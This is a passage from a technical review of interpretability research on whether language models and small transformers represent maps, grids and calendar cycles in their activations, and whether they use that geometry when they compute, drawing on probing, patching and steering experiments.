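The architecture also matters. Sixty recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a running state, predicted just as well. Probes could read the coordinates from their activations, but the coordinates accounted for only part of those activations and never formed a separate stage. The coordinate code therefore seems to arise largely because attention computes averages easily. Averaging is enough to find a walker's position because that position is a sum of the moves in the input. A language model has to get the position of Lyon some other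 way, since it isn't a sum of anything in the prompt.

### Wandering paths and shortest paths

What a model learns about a space also depends on how the paths in its training data run through that space. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 4 × 4 grids. Each sequence used new random names for the 16 points, so a model had to infer the layout from the path in that sequence.

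One model learned to continue 120-step random walks on a grid. By layer 7, its two leading principal components matched the grid's axes, and at layer 8 a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.93. The probe's directions for x and y were almost exactly perpendicular. In the last two layers, clusters of points with the same available moves replaced the map: one for each corner, several for the edge points, grouped by their available moves, and one for all four central points. The legal next moves are invariant to swapping one central point for another, so the final layers don't need to represent the difference.

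A second model read a path that visited every point once and then had to give the shortest route between two points. It always answered correctly, but its encoding had no clear map. Points that mirror each other across the horizontal midline had nearly identical positions in the leading components.

That is surprising, because the task doesn't have this symmetry. Reflecting the grid keeps a route the same length but turns every "north" in it into "south", so a model that had completely merged the mirror images couldn't name the right moves. The information that distinguishes them must be somewhere else, either in weaker components or at other tokens. Baumgartner and colleagues found evidence that it is at other tokens: this model kept relying on the path's direction words through all 12 layers, while the wandering model could do without them from layer 8 on. They attribute the mirroring to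 symmetries in the training paths.

On 5 × 5 grids, the wandering model still predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly. The shortest-path model found only 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite one. Further training on random walks raised the shortest-path model's scores on larger grids, but it kept relying on the direction words. The two kinds of model also differed in their task and in which tokens counted towards the loss, so the differences in their results may not be due to their paths alone.

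A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They judged from the outputs that even the best model was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different view of the model trained on random walks by counting the intersections they could identify from its activations at least 90% of the time.

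| Training routes | Layers | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 48 | 99.6% |

The last two models are the same size, so size can't explain the gap between them. A likely reason is that random walks eventually use every street out of an intersection, while efficient routes avoid many of them. The models trained on shortest paths did learn a circular encoding of the direction to the destination.

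A linear probe recovered latitude and longitude from the random-walk model's average activation at each intersection, with an R² of 0.988. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.53 and 0.47 on the two coordinates. This high baseline probably arises because most training rides, though they wander, start close to their destination, with a median shortest route of nine moves. Rides through an intersection therefore mostly have destinations nearby, and averaging activations over many rides leaves a trace of the location even when the weights are random.

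These activations, however, are organised more strongly by legal moves than by location. When Beckmann and colleagues clustered the intersections by their activations, the clusters agreed much better with the sets of legal moves than with areas of the map (0.57 against 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An intersection's activations can therefore be closer to those of a distant intersection with the same exits than to those of the next one down the street.

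### How far this carries to ordinary text

All of these models were trained on exact answers or legal moves, and most were trained on nothing else. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* comes closer to ordinary language models because it starts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model already trained on general text. The study trained it further on sentences that give the distance and bearing between 1,024 invented places. Together, distance and bearing determine the map except for a shift of the whole map. After this training, a nonlinear probe could predict the coordinates of places it had not been fitted on with an R² of 1.00, compared with about zero before.

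Training on descriptions of shortest routes alone gave 0.89. These descriptions included directions and distances, such as "go east on this road for 3 km", so adding up the steps gives the displacement. The Manhattan taxi data listed turns without lengths, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. The training that produced the clean map also made the model lose its general language abilities.

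Large models can use distances to link a new name to what they have already learned. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. This task differs from the Atlantis one, despite the seemingly opposite results, because Paris already had a place in the model and Atlantis needed a new one. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. This suggests that the model was matching the code name to a famous city more than working out a position.

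Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that many results of this type arise because fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector, which pushes the model towards a general concept. One such vector couldn't distinguish five cities learned together, so it can't fully explain the result here, but the finding is another reason not to assume that such successes involve building a map.

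Predicting ordinary text involves many of these tasks at once, because text mentions distances, directions, routes and neighbours. Park's results suggest that such a mixture should favour a shared and fairly prominent map, which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that location appears within about the first dozen components in Llama-2. But some predictions, such as a place's language or currency, depend on borders, and for those any two towns in the same country are interchangeable. If the Manhattan models are a guide, places with the same continuations will be represented close together, and the activations will contain both the map and groupings that have little to do with distance.

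None of these experiments tests the wave account directly, because none used text in which the names of closer places occur together more often. One could generate such text from a chosen kernel, with and without a drop at borders, and train small transformers on it. The theory predicts which waves should appear and how strong each should be, and the researcher would know the kernel instead of having to estimate it.

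## Whether models compute with the geometry they hold

A model could encode a perfect map without ever using it. To test whether a model shifts and rotates its own encodings, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the geometry predicts. They have done this fairly thoroughly for days and months, but much less for places.

### How to change an activation

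The simplest method is ablation, which removes part of the computation, usually by setting a neuron to zero. A neuron is one unit in an MLP, the type of block that alternates with attention in a transformer. It measures the activation along some direction and adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. If zeroing a neuron makes certain predictions worse, the model was relying on it for them.

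Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from one prompt into another. If a patch from a question about August makes the model answer a question about May as though it were about August, the copied part encodes the month. Steering adds a vector to an activation, so it can test whether the effect grows with the vector's length. If a model stores latitude as a coordinate, doubling the vector's length should move a city twice as far north.

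Any large enough change damages a model's output, so these results mean little without a comparison with random changes of the same size. Even if moving August's activation to May's place on the circle of months makes the model answer for May, this shows only that the model reads the month from the circle. It may still count forward in some other way.

### Adding months on decimal circles

To move a month at the angle α forward by the angle β, a model would have to compute

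cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching formula for the sine. Each term multiplies a number that depends on the month by one that depends on the offset. Small transformers can learn to add this way when researchers train them only on modular addition, according to earlier work that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reviews. Engels and colleagues went further in that paper. From interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they concluded that the circles of days and months are the "fundamental unit of computation" when these models answer questions about the calendar.

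Feucht and colleagues concluded instead that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 and converting 14 into February. The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't rotate around a circle of months. If it did, adding 20 months would be the same as adding eight, and moving past December would be no harder than moving past June. Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the offset was at most twelve, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year.

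Llama gets questions with longer offsets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from such questions into plain addition prompts, the model output the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month (30 into June).

Patching also worked in the opposite direction. Copying an activation from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months made Llama answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as Llama answers correctly without intervention.

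Circles do play a part in the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 7, 12 or 24. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum 22 lies at 144° on the circle with period 5, 72° on the circle with period 10 and 36° on the circle with period 20. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these angles on plain addition and used them to steer the calendar questions. For instance, lowering the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering moved the outputs towards the intended answers only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activation probably encode the sum as well.

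They traced most of the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 86%. The 28 include every neuron that matters for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 read the month, day or hour with one set of weights and the offset with another, then multiply the two readings, giving the kind of product the rotation formula needs. Neurons with the same period write vectors that add up to a vector pointing at the sum's angle.

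Llama therefore does compute with circular geometry, but the symmetry it uses belongs to the decimal system and not to the calendar.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Replacing August's point on the circle with May's would change the answer on either account, since Llama has to identify the month before converting it to a number. The accounts differ on the next step, for which Feucht and colleagues have more detailed evidence. That evidence comes from a single model and covers only questions that count forward, so Mistral may work differently.

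### Along the curve or straight across

Researchers can also move a model's activations directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged its activations over questions with the same answer, producing one point for each day, month, letter or age. They then fitted a smooth curve through each set of points in order and steered the activations from one point to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

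The two paths would be the same if the points lay on a line, as in a coordinate code, but on a circle they differ a great deal. For example, the midpoint of the straight line between two days of the week that are three days apart lies 22% of the radius from the centre, so the activation there hardly favours any day.

Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words. The table gives the average distance between the model's output probabilities during steering and the nearest point on a curve fitted to its normal outputs. A distance of 0 means the output lies on that curve.

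| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of answers. The paths they found followed the fitted curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

One test assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of the words visited on a random walk through it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the predicted position up or down the grid and left its horizontal position almost unchanged. Steering can thus shift a position on a map that the model has inferred from its prompt.

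These results show that the shape of the activations governs the answers, but not that the model itself moves along the curve. For the calendar questions, Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, ten layers after Llama has done the addition. Activations that lead to similar answers are bound to be similar this close to the output, so a path through them will produce the answers in order.

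*Spokes, not a Ring* supports this reading with a similar experiment. When the researchers steered the weekday's token at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. The space between two days also doesn't seem to represent the hours between them. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation part of the way to the next day hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large change outside the ring, in the direction that separates late hours from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

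This counts against treating every point on a fitted curve as meaningful, but not against a symmetry under shifts by whole days, which is the only symmetry the calendar has. Places are a better candidate than days for a continuous encoding, because there are towns between Lyon and Geneva but no days between Monday and Tuesday.

Nobody appears to have compared straight and curved steering for real places, although the results could distinguish between the rival views. If a model stores coordinates, steering it in a straight line from Lisbon to Warsaw should move its answer through Spain, France and Germany. If it stores only country labels, the answer should jump from Portugal to Poland.

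### Comparing a count with a line width

The clearest case of a model shifting its own encoding concerns position in text. To predict a line break in a document with fixed-width lines, a model must know how many characters the current line has and how many fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model represents the running count along a curve in activation space, and that attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width.

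The formula for waves shows how a twist can make such a comparison. An attention head multiplies the activations of two tokens by fixed matrices and takes the inner product of the results. Suppose the count i and the width w are both encoded by waves with strengths r and wavenumbers k, and one matrix turns each of the count's sine and cosine pairs by the angle kt. The inner product is then the sum of the terms

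r² cos k(i + t − w),

which is largest when i = w − t. If lines hold 80 characters and t is 5, the head responds most strongly at character 75, just before the line runs out. A single wave would respond again one wavelength later, but several waves with different wavelengths have their main peak in only one place.

Rotating every pair by kt is the fixed map that equivariance requires, and the model applies it here. The task suits a transformer because the shift is always the same, so training can build it into the weights. Adding months is harder because the offset changes with every question, so no single rotation works.

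Comparing the latitudes of two cities is more like the line-break task than the calendar task, so the kind of mechanism used for line breaks could in principle handle it. But training puts far less pressure on a model to learn the latitude comparison. Predicting text with fixed line widths often requires comparing lengths, and small errors make the predictions worse, whereas predicting ordinary text rarely depends on the exact latitude of anything.

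### Space neurons and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark made the first interventions on places. They searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probes they had trained. Some of these neurons individually track location or date fairly well across all the types of place or work in the data. Since no one had trained the neurons on coordinates, Gurnee and Tegmark took them as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features.

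They then zeroed two space neurons and two time neurons in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of the top ten passages were about climate. In a typical one, the phrase "tropical savanna climate", describing a town, is followed by the matching Köppen code, "Aw". Without the neuron, the loss on that code rose by 2.1, so its probability fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other space neuron, the word to be predicted in many of the passages was "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna.

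Both lists could arise without a map. A neuron that responds to tropical places would help with climate codes, and one that responds to European places would help with "Europe", even if the model did not represent how far apart the places are. The lists also show only the ten worst cases for each neuron and don't compare it with other neurons.

The experiment on time is more informative. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19" and held one time neuron at a series of values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works tested, a song, a film and a book. Moving along a single direction can therefore change the date the model gives. This would happen if the model stored dates along a line, but also if the neuron simply made some digits more likely than others.

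### Moving a city

Chen and colleagues edited whole activations. Using a probe for latitude and longitude, they changed a city's activation step by step to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true location.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited the representation of the city's location in an earlier layer. In GPT-Neo, edits towards the true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits away from it lowered it, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. This shows that the effect of an edit reaches the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo uses the information, because the classifier is not part of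 the model.

In their other experiment, they gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and compared the next word it predicted with the correct country.

| | Edits towards the true location | Edits away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +0.002 | −0.50 |
| Change in top-five accuracy | +0.004 | −0.70 |
| Average change in the score of the correct country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

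Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so improving its coordinates could add little, while removing them did great harm. A simpler explanation is that the two edits differ greatly in size. Moving towards a target ends when the probe's error reaches zero, but moving away has no limit. If each of their 80 steps changed the error by 5%, moving towards the target would shrink it to 2% of its original size, and moving away would grow it to 50 times that size. An activation so far from normal could ruin the prediction whether or not the model uses location. Adding random noise, as in the first experiment, would have been a useful control here, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so for the next-word test.

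The edits gave the model the right coordinates but raised its accuracy at naming the country by only 0.2 percentage points. Either the model already had those coordinates, or it doesn't use them to name countries.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in Llama 2 13B's activations that vary with the number the model gives when asked for a birth year, a population or a longitude. The model correctly says that Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they pushed the model's activation for Popper further along one of these directions, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012.

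They measured success by the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the answer. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read, with an R² of 0.43, yet edits to it worked better than edits to birth years, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.84. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79, but its correlation was only 0.55, the lowest they report. How well a linear formula can read a quantity is evidently a poor guide to whether the same direction controls it.

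A likely reason is that some of the directions just encode "a larger number". Edits meant to change birth years also changed the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which could be legitimate because people live for a limited time. But across all edits in this model, the average correlation was 0.58 for properties they weren't meant to change, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties partly share an encoding of small and large numbers. Making a model state a larger longitude is therefore weak evidence that the edit moved a place east on an internal map.

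### Stars placed to within a degree

The study of the night sky gives another reason to separate a model's spatial encoding from the coordinates it can state. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked their models directly for the right ascension and declination of about 100 stars and other objects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of them within 1°, about as well as the other models that can reason before answering, but it was the only model in which the researchers could hardly find the sphere. They wondered whether raw text was unfamiliar to a model that OpenAI had trained on a special chat format, but putting the prompts into that format made the sphere even harder to find.

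The other models represent a sphere, but far too coarsely to explain their answers. The median error is 12° at best, and a circle of that radius on the sky covers about 144 times the area of one with a radius of 1°. The models must get the exact coordinates elsewhere, most likely from memorised figures.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the sphere because the models could reason before stating coordinates, while the probes read activations from unfinished sentences without any reasoning. A finer map might appear while a model works out the coordinates. An error of 12° also matters less if the sphere only helps a model name neighbouring constellations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich made no interventions, so they leave the sphere's role open. One could test it by rotating the part of Sirius's activation that lies in the sphere and checking whether the model then names the constellations around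 the star's new position.

### Which city is farther north?

Deciding which of two cities is farther north requires a comparison, not just recall of a latitude. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this kind of comparison with questions like "Is Cairo's latitude higher than Jerusalem's?" and others about who was born or died first. They found the direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that best tracks the quantity being compared, added a multiple of it to the activations at the name of the second place or person, and counted how often the answer flipped between yes and no.

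The edits flipped many more answers than random directions did for births and deaths, but the gap was small for latitude. However, the model could barely do the latitude task. With the best of ten wordings, it answered 56% of the latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75% for births and deaths, and guessing would give about 50%.

El-Shangiti and colleagues kept only places whose latitude Llama 3 8B could state to the nearest degree or so, and a linear formula could read latitude from the model's activations with an R² above 0.8. The model still couldn't reliably say which of two latitudes was higher.

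The flips for births and deaths are also less conclusive than they look, because the count includes every change of answer, whether or not it goes in the direction that the edit predicts. A sharper test for places would add a vector that moves Cairo 5° north in the model's representation. The model should then place Cairo north of Jerusalem, which is really about 2° north of it, but still south of Rome, which is about 12° north of it. The same vector should also move Lima or Osaka 5° north. No one seems to have run such an experiment on the larger models of 2025 and 2026, which presumably answer these questions much better.

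De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed each of 249 British towns five to a thousand miles "from the city of", leaving the model to name the city. They patched in activations from the same sentence with the word "near". Patches at the end of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", had a strong effect in the early layers, and the effect was generally larger for longer distances. The model therefore uses the stated distance when it predicts a city, but the experiment doesn't show whether it picks a city at that distance. The researchers call their results preliminary.

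*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) covers reasoning about relations, orientation and coordinates. Patching activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the answers towards those for a different scene. But the spatial encodings were short-lived, differed from task to task and only weakly influenced the model's decisions. If every spatial task used the same general map, the encodings would have overlapped much more.

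A model may not need a map to answer everyday questions about a city. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, includes a test in which an intervention has to change a city's country, continent or language without changing the other two. It reports that methods can generally separate the three. This would be impossible on a map, because moving Paris to Asia would also take it out of France. If a model instead answers by looking up separate facts, an intervention can change one fact at a time. The interventions on places so far are consistent with this kind of lookup, and none has shown a model shifting or rotating its map.
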